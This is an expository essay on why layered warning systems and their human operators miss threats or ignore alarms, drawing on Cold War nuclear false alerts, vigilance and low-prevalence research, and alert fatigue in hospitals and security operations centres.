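The political scientist Scott Sagan drew a less comforting conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alerts were "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems produce sooner or later, and symptoms of deeper problems in the command system's design. He criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a mistake with a tape, and for persuading themselves that the system was foolproof. He also argued that the alerts could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet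 missile tests or a political crisis.

On this view, redundancy (having spare layers in case one fails) can reduce safety as well as increase it, because an extra layer can itself fail or affect the others in ways its designers did not expect. The line-test message, for example, was a safeguard against broken communications, but without it the faulty circuit would have had no stream of zeros to turn into false reports of missiles.

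Adding one protection can also lead an organisation to give up another. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. By 1980, Brown explained, the warning system was good enough for the bombers to wait on the ground and take off when a warning came. SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' alert status after any missile warning, however unlikely, which he called a "necessary consequence". Better warning had made each false warning matter more. The exchange may still have been a good one, since flying armed bombers had its own dangers, but the gain in safety was smaller than the improvement in the sensors would suggest.

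A crisis could cause errors in several layers at once. When officers think war is likely, they need less evidence to believe a warning, at every level from the radar station to the general's office. Petrov's decision is evidence that a person can resist this pressure, but it is only one case.

The reply to Sagan that people did catch these false warnings deserves some weight. The two-sensor design exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980, several people noticed independently, and any order to launch nuclear weapons would have needed further decisions by senior leaders. Hart and Goldwater also defended starting the bombers' engines as a prudent and limited step, because bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack. Counting every such precaution as a near-disaster would exaggerate the danger.

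The record is too short to support Brown's certainty, however. Five American alerts between October 1979 and June 1980 were serious enough for GAO to list them as threat assessment conferences, and the officers identified all five correctly. A system that misjudged one such alert in ten would still get all five right about 59% of the time. The thousands of routine conferences add little evidence, because most concerned events that were easy to dismiss.

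Official opinion also became less confident. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that after the false warnings American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". That is hard to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's conclusion that the country was in no way close to nuclear war. The two accounts probably differ partly because they meant different things by a reaction, which could be anything from starting engines to launching missiles.

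### From a reliable picture to the right amount of trust

A layered system can be more reliable than any of its sensors if the sensors have mostly separate weaknesses, the decision rule reflects the harm each kind of error would cause, and there is some way to detect mistakes in the central plot. NORAD's system met these conditions better after 1980 than before. But step 5 would not follow even if a system met them perfectly, because improving a system does not by itself make its operators' trust match its reliability.

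Petrov's doubts about the satellites were justified in 1983. If an officer in the same bunker had kept those doubts after the second satellite arrived and engineers had corrected the software, the officer would have trusted the system too little and might have doubted a real warning. An operator's trust can also rise faster than the system improves, in which case adding a good layer leaves the operator less well calibrated than before.

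Operators are especially likely to misjudge agreement between detectors. On the network in the table, one event in 50,000 is a real threat, and each detector is 90 times as likely to flag a threat as a harmless event. When two screens both flag an event, the chance that it is a threat is about 14% if they show two independent detectors, but about 0.2% if they show the same detector twice. The screens may look the same in both cases, and an operator who confuses the two will misjudge the chance of a threat by a factor of more than 70.

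Experience would correct such mistakes if operators saw enough outcomes, but the missile-warning crews saw few that mattered. Dozens of Soviet test launches showed them that the sensors could detect missiles, but these mostly flew in harmless directions, and the crews never saw the system perform in an attack. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. Officers therefore had little evidence for judging how far to trust a display that disagreed with the sensors.

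Lessons officers learned at one post might not have applied at another. In 1985 GAO found that computers at NORAD and other commands processed data differently, and that false events were still occurring. These differences can help reveal an error, as the conflicting displays did in June 1980, but they can also leave officers unsure whether a disagreement comes from a fault or just a different method of calculation.

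The operators' behaviour doesn't show how well they had calibrated their trust. SAC sent its crews to the bombers on 6 June, three days after learning that the display could show missiles that did not exist. The duty officer was under orders to respond to any indication of attack, so the response doesn't necessarily mean that the officer trusted the display too much. To measure calibration, someone would have had to ask the officers how likely each warning was to be real and compare their answers with the results.

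For step 5 to follow, operators would also have to know how well each layer performs in the situation they face and which layers are likely to fail together. An organisation can help them by marking which sensor each display depends on, recording faults that caused no harm, and planting test events that pass through the whole chain. This will probably become harder as the system grows, because the number of pairs of layers that might share a weakness rises from one with two layers to 45 with ten.

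## Watching for rare events

Organisations often rely on the operator to notice whatever the detectors miss. The detector in the worked example missed about one threat every five days, among roughly five million events that it hadn't flagged. To catch that threat, a person would have to keep looking at material that is almost all harmless and recognise the exception when it came. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War and have found that people do it badly.

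### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blip of a surfaced submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on military crews, notes that the operators missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard.

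Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his clock test, published in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Accounts differ on whether there were 12 skips every 20 minutes or every 30, so the signal rate was either one movement in 100 or one in 150. Some participants watched for two hours without a break, while others watched for one hour, or for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

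Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Participants who rested after their first half-hour recovered completely. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and later experiments have found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

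The size of the decline in detection over time is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. The decline was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones, such as Mackworth's pointer. Teichner blamed the larger decline on eye fatigue. He called the overall decline "more presumed than established" and complained that researchers gave participants too little practice, rarely measured how well they detected the signal when fresh, and averaged their results over periods so long that they hid the steepest part of the decline.

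### Exhausted or bored

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. The other is underload, in which so little happens that the watcher's mind drifts. Giving operators more to do should help them if they are bored but harm them if they are exhausted.

Several findings favour exhaustion over mindlessness as the explanation for the decline in performance. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which leaves them no safe moment to rest. Grier (2003) compared the usual task, in which people press a button for the rare signal, with a version meant to encourage mindlessness, in which they press for every ordinary event and hold back for the signal. Performance declined in both,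 and participants reported equally high workload and stress. Fisk and Schneider found no decline on tasks that people had practised for several hundred trials and could do with little effort.

Other findings look more like boredom. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, participants monitored between six and 36 sources at once for several hours and showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply without any rest. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because other participants did no better when a second display showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone" where they had been told to expect more signals. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the mind-wandering of 60 people as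 they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that mind-wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

More complexity doesn't reliably help, though. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays, their performance declined from the first signals. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several causes probably operate together.

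Outside the laboratory, operators also have other tasks. Jones and Endsley studied 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which people had lost track of the situation. In Gawron's summary, the major problem was failure to monitor, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. This differs from being worn down by watching, because the distracted people had stopped watching to do something else.

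### What false alarms reveal about misses

False alarms can help show whether the vigilance decrement comes from lower sensitivity or a stricter threshold. Suppose an operator reports 85% of signals and 2% of harmless events at the start of a watch, but only 75% of signals later. A stricter threshold would also reduce the false-alarm rate below 2%, whereas lower sensitivity alone would not.

| | Signals reported | Harmless events reported | Calculated d′ |
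|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 2% | 3.09 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 75% | 0.8% | 3.09 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 75% | 4.5% | 2.37 |
| Later, not watching 12% of the time | 75% | 1.8% | 2.78 |

The third row assumes that the threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint between the two humps. In the last row, the operator performs as well as before when watching but sometimes looks away or daydreams. Hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion, and the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity, which could lead a manager to order better screens when the operator needs a break.

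The first experiments to make this comparison had conflicting results. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold became stricter while d′ held steady, whereas Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. Parasuraman later suggested that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, he had some participants listen for a slightly louder tone in a series, which required them to remember the usual loudness, and others listen for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which did not. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but d′ fell only for people comparing loudness at the faster rate, 30 sounds a minute.

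In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected that the loss could be an illusion. Most participants in these experiments make hardly any false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. If they then adopt a stricter threshold, only their hits drop noticeably, which looks like lost sensitivity.

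To avoid this problem, Thomson's team asked people to report words for four-legged animals and gave some of them occasional lures, such as the names of other creatures. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to real targets with responses to lures, the threshold still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that the illusion can occur but think that concluding sensitivity never falls goes too far. They also describe a large data set in which an apparent loss of sensitivity turned out, on reanalysis, to be lapses like those in the last row of the table.

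A stricter threshold is partly a sensible reaction to experience. Participants usually practise with frequent signals, so they begin the watch expecting too many and then learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this account, and suggests that people adjust until they report about as many signals as there are. But that rule ignores how harmful a miss is. With 20 threats a day, it would produce about 20 reports a day, while the organisation in the earlier example, for which a miss was as bad as 6,300 false alarms, needed about 1,020.

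### When the target stays in view

Mackworth's skips were over in a second, but an X-ray image of a bag stays on the screen until the screener decides, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. People still miss rare targets in these images, even in the first half hour of watching.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found it in trained radiologists and in officers of the TSA, the agency that screens American air passengers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence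 visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a matching figure for common threats, it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to rarity.

Real targets are often rarer than those in the experiments. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four women in every 1,000 screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Detectors can help by removing most of the harmless cases before anyone looks. In the worked example, the reviewer saw 1,020 alerts a day, of which about 2% were real. Experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets at about that prevalence than when half the images contain one, so the assumption that the reviewer recognises 90% of real threats may be optimistic. The stricter detector sent only 220 alerts a day, of which almost 9% were real. The reviewer should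 find real threats easier to catch when they are less rare, which is another reason to prefer the stricter detector.

People searching for rare targets answer "nothing here" more quickly and look at fewer objects before they give up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes a shift towards a stricter threshold, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Someone who has just cleared 99 bags may also press "clear" out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that such motor habits can account for the effect in some circumstances. If habit were the only cause, screeners would need only a short delay before they could answer, or a button to take back their last answer.

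Wolfe and colleagues made people wait before responding, but the effect remained. Eye-tracking also suggests that slips of the finger are only part of the problem. Becker and colleagues had 32 students search displays of 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the trials. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. In 17.8% of the trials with a target, they missed it without ever looking directly at it, so more than half of their misses were probably failures to search. Someone who never saw the target wouldn't know to correct their answer. The remaining misses, where students looked at the target but didn't report it, could include slips.

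### The loss of practice

Someone on standby may also have to take over when the detector fails, and automation makes this harder. Organisations usually automate the routine cases and leave people the ones the machine can't handle, but people learn to handle difficult cases partly by dealing with many ordinary ones. The more ordinary cases the machine handles, the less practised its supervisor will be when it breaks down, and a very reliable machine may break down only in circumstances that nobody has seen before. If a SAGE computer had failed during an attack, for example, its officers would have had to do the work that the filterers at Bentley Priory had practised on every shift.

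In 1997, Kaber and Endsley, whom Gawron quotes, listed the decay of manual skill among the drawbacks of making people monitor automation. They recommended that people and computers share the work instead. In one of their arrangements, both the person and the computer propose options, the person chooses one, and the computer carries it out. A security team could do something similar by having analysts search a sample of raw logs before they see the detector's output.

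The argument is strongest for skills that the operator no longer uses at all. Analysts who judge alerts all day keep that skill, but they may lose the ability to find an attack in unflagged traffic. The organisation may still be safer with the detector, since a well-practised person working alone might miss far more than an excellent detector supervised by someone out of practice. Drills can restore some of the practice, but they can also be mistaken for real attacks. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack because a simulation was running on the live computers.

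### Breaks, second readers and planted threats

There is good evidence that breaks reduce the vigilance decrement. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotating operators to a different task should help in the same way, unless the new task also involves watching for something rare. But if operators rotate every half hour, most of the decline can happen before they move. Breaks may do little for the low-prevalence effect, because the target is just as rare when the screener comes back.

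Many attempts to remove that effect have failed. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't work, and neither did splitting each image into two halves shown one after the other. Video-recording participants made them better at finding targets in general, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. Studies of having two people search each image have produced mixed results, and adding a second person is expensive.

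Taylor and colleagues did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. People often picked the real target, but they also had to pick something from every harmless image, so at an airport every bag would need a second look. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step that asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target.

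Planted threats look more practical. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score is too low has to take more training. Airports use the system mainly to train and assess screeners, but it also means that screeners see threats more often. It can also provide the feedback that most real watches lack, and experiments since Mackworth's have found that feedback reduces the vigilance decrement.

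Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve the detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 test images, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the targets in the original 250. The benefit was not measurably different whether the test images came in a single block, with targets in half of them, or were scattered among the originals, with targets in all of them. In an eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but they did not look at more items before giving up. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

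False alarms did not rise, and the researchers took this as evidence that the students had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. That inference has a weakness similar to the one Thomson's team identified, because a small change in the threshold is hard to detect when false alarms are around 1%. The eye movements are better evidence. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms, and at an airport each false alarm means searching an innocent passenger's bag. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

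An airport might also need a lot of planted threats. Adding 50 planted targets to the students' 250 images raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting a threat in one of every 100 bags would raise the share only to about 1%, the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. That would still be better than having almost no threats, but the size of the improvement has to be measured with working screeners, whose targets are more varied than a T or an O.

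The choice of planted threats also matters. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 students searched for two targets, and the researchers varied how often they planted each one. Students improved most on a target when every planted image contained it, and not at all on a target that was never planted. If an airport planted only guns and knives, its screeners' test scores could therefore rise without the screeners getting any better at finding bombs.

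## Why operators stop responding to alerts

A screener who misses a rare weapon has usually had nothing to prompt a closer look, but operators also fail to act on alerts. In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, an American retailer, and installed software to steal customers' card details. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that a malware detector Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million raised an alert about the software. The security team in Bangalore passed the alert to the team in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

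Alarm fatigue means that operators respond more slowly to alerts, or not at all, after receiving many that needed no action. The term covers at least three situations. Operators may lack the time to look at an alert. They may have the time but no longer believe that alerts like it are ever real (learned disbelief). Or they may have decided that other alerts deserve their attention more (deliberate prioritising), which is a normal part of triage.

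An unanswered alert looks the same in the records whether operators doubted it or had no time to check it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert, but a long queue would have had the same result. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiring another analyst helps a team that lacks time, but if nobody believes the alerts, the new analyst may soon close them as quickly as everyone else does.

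Alert fatigue is also hard to measure. Ndichu and colleagues propose three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody records a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. By their criterion, a centre has alert fatigue if any of these exceeds a limit suited to that site. But an analyst who gave up and closed every alert as harmless would pass all three tests. Every alert would have a decision, and no harmless alert would be called malicious. If 2% of alerts were real, the analyst would also be right 98% of the time throughout the shift. Planted attacks would reveal the problem, because the analyst would close those as harmless too.

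### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by warning people of a coming shock. In his basic set-up, participants received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Apparently, few people who let the first warning pass acted on the later ones, even though these came closer to the shock.

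Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

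Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when every alarm looks the same. Suppose there are 100 alarms and 25 are true. An operator who responds to 25 of the 100 at random will respond to about six true alarms and 19 false ones on average. The table compares this with the two simpler strategies.

| Response to 100 alarms, 25 of them true | True alarms missed | False alarms acted on | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
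|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Ignore all | 25 | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| Respond to 25 at random | 19 | 19 | 38 | 206 |

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is never the best strategy, however harmful missed threats or unnecessary responses are. If responding to one alarm is worthwhile, so is responding to every other alarm that looks the same. An operator who has time for only a quarter of the alarms may have to respond to just a quarter, but that share depends on the time available and would not change if the alarms became more accurate.

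People often match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be correct, even when this costs them money. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people do this when the outcomes have no pattern to discover, and that many of them rate always choosing the likelier option as the better strategy once someone describes it. People who match also score lower on a test of how readily they question their first answer. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive habit that people can override but often don't.

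*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found less matching than Bliss had. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass, with no way to check whether the alarm was right. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, and points were worth money. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The researchers told the students these figures after a practice round.

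By the second block of 100 decisions, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time was responding to about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all of theirs. The 16% is an average of very different people, so it doesn't show that each student matched their response rate to how often the alarms were true. Most of the group ignored nearly every alarm, a few responded to about a fifth, and one student responded to nearly all. Across the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. A manager who saw only a team's average response rate could easily mistake a few people who had stopped responding for a whole team that was slightly too selective.

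Ignoring the alarms was the best strategy in this game when fewer than half were true, because responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one carried the same penalty. Ignoring them also left more time for the sums, and students with less accurate alarms completed more of them. Manzey and colleagues think the students who kept responding were reluctant to ignore an alarm altogether.

When students in later experiments could check an alarm against other data before deciding, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. Giving them an additional task did affect this result. Learned disbelief may therefore be easier to overcome than it looks if operators have the means and the time to check. Most security analysts have the means, since they can open the logs.

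### Hospitals and security centres

Hospital staff work with some of the least reliable alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. It also cites studies by Drew and colleagues (2014) and Bonafide and colleagues (2015) as evidence that the cry-wolf effect slows responses to real emergencies. But a nurse who has had many alarms in the past hour may also have been busy, so a slow response could reflect either disbelief or lack of time. To separate the two, researchers would have to know what else the nurse was doing.

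Figures on the number of alerts in security operations centres mostly come from companies that sell products for handling alerts. According to Conklin and colleagues, the vendor Vectra AI reported in 2023 that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false positives. A promotional article in The Hacker News by Intezer, another vendor, puts the average at about 450,000 a year, or roughly 1,200 a day, with about 60% unreviewed. Vectra AI's average is almost four times Intezer's, perhaps because the companies have different customers or count different things as alerts.

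The Intezer article also claims that a typical organisation misses about 54 real threats a year, because nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert classed as low-severity or informational. It calculates the 54 as 1% of 450,000 alerts, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The 1% is also a share of incidents, not of alerts, so 54 would be right only if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year.

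Alert fatigue may also lead experienced staff to leave. Security Magazine reports that 62% of respondents to an industry survey, the *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report*, said it had contributed to turnover. A replacement won't know which servers run unusual but legitimate software, so the same queue of alerts will take longer to clear.

### What "99% false positives" meant

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often missed attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

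One lead analyst told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. The researchers asked what analysts meant by a false positive and found that most of these alarms were benign triggers, the accurate alerts about legitimate activity that were also common at Illinois. Some concerned risks that an organisation had chosen to tolerate. For example, one company's detector kept reporting outdated versions of Java, a common software platform, with known security weaknesses. These alerts were accurate, because many of the company's customers still used the old versions.

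Another alert came from a genuine error. Attackers sometimes try to insert the database command "drop table", which deletes a table of data, into a website. A customer of the same security company sold a piece of furniture whose name contained those words, and every sale set off the alert because the rule matched the text, even though there was no sign of an attack.

Analysts could learn to ignore both alerts, but the risks would differ. A furniture sale has no bearing on the shop's security, so a context-aware rule could exclude it with little risk. The Java alert concerns a real weakness that an intruder could use. If analysts learn to close alerts about old software on sight, they may close one caused by an attack on that software. Calling both alerts false positives hides this difference and makes the detector look worse than it is. This use of the term may help explain why a 2019 study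 by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false positives a serious problem, although most of Alahmadi's survey respondents said they were frequent.

The interviews also suggest how cautious analysts can make their colleagues disbelieve alerts. Staff at companies that monitor other organisations' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. One engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to alert the customer. Passing everything on protects the analysts but leaves the team receiving the alerts with a long list of mostly harmless warnings. Something similar could have happened between Bangalore and Minneapolis, though Alahmadi and colleagues don't say how many other alerts Minneapolis was receiving.

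### Twelve analysts and six alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six alert cases from their own network, dating from some weeks before. Two were real threats and four were false positives. The analysts had to classify each case and explain their verdict. They had 30 minutes, their usual tools and access to a database describing each machine.

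The 12 analysts got 60 of their 72 decisions right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained why correctly, usually after finding the scanner in the database. In another case, 11 analysts recognised that alerts set off by developers' ordinary work were harmless, but only one could explain why, and some said the activity just felt normal.

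That feeling may be good enough on most days. But an analyst who knows that a particular scanner has permission will notice if the same traffic starts coming from another machine, while one who just finds the traffic familiar may not. Experience didn't reliably improve explanations either, and one of the weakest sets came from someone with more than ten years in IT.

Three analysts dismissed a real alert about a computer contacting a server that attackers use to control infected machines. One analyst dismissed an alert about a malicious script, and another gave no verdict on it. In total, the analysts recognised 19 of 24 real threats, or 79%, in an exercise where a third of the cases were real. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they might miss a larger share on an ordinary shift, when real threats are much rarer. But they would not usually have to judge six unrelated cases in half an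 hour and explain each in writing.

Many of the analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the database. They struggled to find and sort the data in time to check an alert. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but the finding fits what Manzey and colleagues found with students, who benefited from being able to check alerts until a heavier workload got in the way.

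### Is ignoring alerts rational?

Ignoring an alert is rational if the expected harm from a miss is too small to justify the work of investigating. Under the rule described earlier, an alert with a 2% chance of being real is worth investigating if a miss is at least about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Few security managers would set the ratio lower for a serious intrusion, so by this rule their analysts should investigate every alert.

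When analysts cannot investigate every alert, a false alarm takes time from other alerts, and they may miss a real threat as a result. An alert with a 2% chance of being real may be worth investigating on a quiet night but not when five more promising ones are waiting. Some types of alert are also far less likely to be real than others, and analysts can reasonably leave those until last.

Conklin and colleagues accept that an operator who has seen a long history of false alarms can rationally conclude that a display is mostly noise, but point out that this conclusion is catastrophic when a real attack arrives. A long history can also be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an analyst has investigated 300 alerts of one type and all were harmless. If 1% of such alerts were real, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the analyst can be fairly confident only that fewer than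 1% are real. For an organisation that considers a miss 6,300 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring the alerts is justified only if fewer than one in 6,300 is real. To be equally confident of that, the analyst would need to investigate about 19,000 alerts in a row and find them all harmless. Alerts closed without investigation don't count, because nobody knows whether they were real.

If attackers learn that a team ignores a certain type of alert, they can choose methods that trigger it. The past record for that type of alert will then understate the danger.

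Ignoring alerts can be rational for the analyst even when it harms the organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close. Investigating thoroughly worsens an analyst's performance record there, while a missed attack mostly harms the employer and its customers. Their engineer describes the opposite incentive, in which analysts who fear blame for a miss report too much. Analysts can respond to either incentive without being careless or misunderstanding probability, so more training in statistics probably wouldn't change what they do.

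Ignoring the alert at Target is harder to defend. The detector had rated it high-risk, and staff in Bangalore had reviewed it and passed it on to Minneapolis. If they were at all selective, the alert was more likely to be real than an average one from the detector. Staff in Minneapolis would have been right to give it little weight only if their colleagues in Bangalore passed on almost everything.

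### What the remedies cost in misses

The 87 main studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey describe many ways to reduce the alert burden, but researchers have tested only a few of these methods in working security centres. Most of the evidence comes from standard datasets, which show how many alerts a method removes but not how analysts respond to the rest.

Raising the detector's threshold is the simplest remedy. Suppose the team in the earlier worked example can investigate only 200 alerts a day and correctly judges every alert it investigates.

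| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Threats found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold; team investigates 200 alerts at random | 1,020 | 3.9 |
| Higher threshold; team investigates 200 alerts at random | 220 | 17.7 |
| Original threshold; team investigates the 200 highest-scoring alerts | 1,020 | 19.4 |
| Original threshold; team investigates everything | 1,020 | 19.8 |

The higher threshold makes the detector miss about two more threats every five days, but the team finds almost 14 more a day because it no longer spends most of its time on weak alerts. Investigating the highest-scoring alerts first works even better, and it keeps the weaker alerts on record, so investigators who learn of an attack can check them for earlier signs of it. A team with enough time to investigate every alert would only miss more threats by raising the threshold, so this remedy suits teams that are short of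 time. It might also make operators more likely to believe alerts, since a larger share would be real, but about 91% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Intezer presents its finding about low-severity alerts as evidence that ranking is dangerous, but if only 1% of incidents begin with such alerts, a team that never looked at them could still find up to 99% of incidents. Ignoring them may be reasonable if they make up most of the queue, unless careful attackers are responsible for most of that 1%. Intezer's article does describe attackers who deliberately avoid setting off more serious alerts.

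Grouping combines related alerts into a single case without requiring the detector to discard any. It would have suited the Illinois break-in, where one captured server produced about 1,100 alerts. However, it also gives the team fewer chances to notice an attack. Suppose an intrusion sets off ten separate alerts and analysts investigate each one 30% of the time, independently. They will investigate at least one about 97% of the time. If the software groups all ten, one hasty decision can dismiss the whole attack, so grouping reduces misses only if analysts recognise more than about 97% of such cases. The true break-even point is probably lower, because an analyst who dismisses one alert will tend to dismiss similar ones. Software can also group an attack with a legitimate scan, and an analyst who recognises the scan may close both.

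Graded alerts show how likely or urgent a threat is. Bliss (1993), in the dissertation behind the experiment with 138 students, found that the seriousness of an alarm had a modest effect on how often people responded. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. Urgency and likelihood are different, though. If designers make unreliable alarms sound urgent, people may respond to them more at first and then learn to discount the urgent sound too.

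Grading alerts causes no extra misses if operators still check the lower grades, but they may not. If the worked example's detector marked its strongest 220 alerts as probable threats and the other 800 as unlikely ones, the lower grade would contain only about one real threat in every 2,000 alerts. Most operators would soon stop opening the lower-grade alerts and then miss as many threats as if the designers had raised the threshold.

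A reassuring label can have the same effect. One analyst in Moosmann's study justified a verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK". Intezer reports that 2,600 of the 82,000 alerts it followed up with memory scans involved an active infection, and that security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as dealt with. Intezer sells an alert investigation service, so these figures need independent confirmation.

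Another approach is to help analysts check alerts faster. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information is useful for each type of alert. It presents evidence for and against each explanation without recommending a verdict. In a trial with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. Simulated analysts also missed fewer attacks with its help. The researchers had no records of real analysts' investigations, so they trained the assistant on simulated analysts' behaviour. An assistant trained on a real team's records might save more time, but it would probably also learn to leave out information that the team had been wrong to overlook.

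### Matching alerts to the operator's workload

All these remedies treat the operator's capacity as fixed, but it varies during a shift. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of alerts to how busy the operator is. They designed such a system for a submarine but have not tested it with a crew or in a simulator.

The operator, a sailor who runs the combat control system as a Fire Control Technician, would also monitor cyber alerts from nearly a thousand connected devices. A warning about a printer's outdated software can appear beside evidence of an intruder, and some alerts result from how the system was installed and never clear. An AI system would investigate the alerts and explain its reasoning, but would produce more explanations than the sailor could read.

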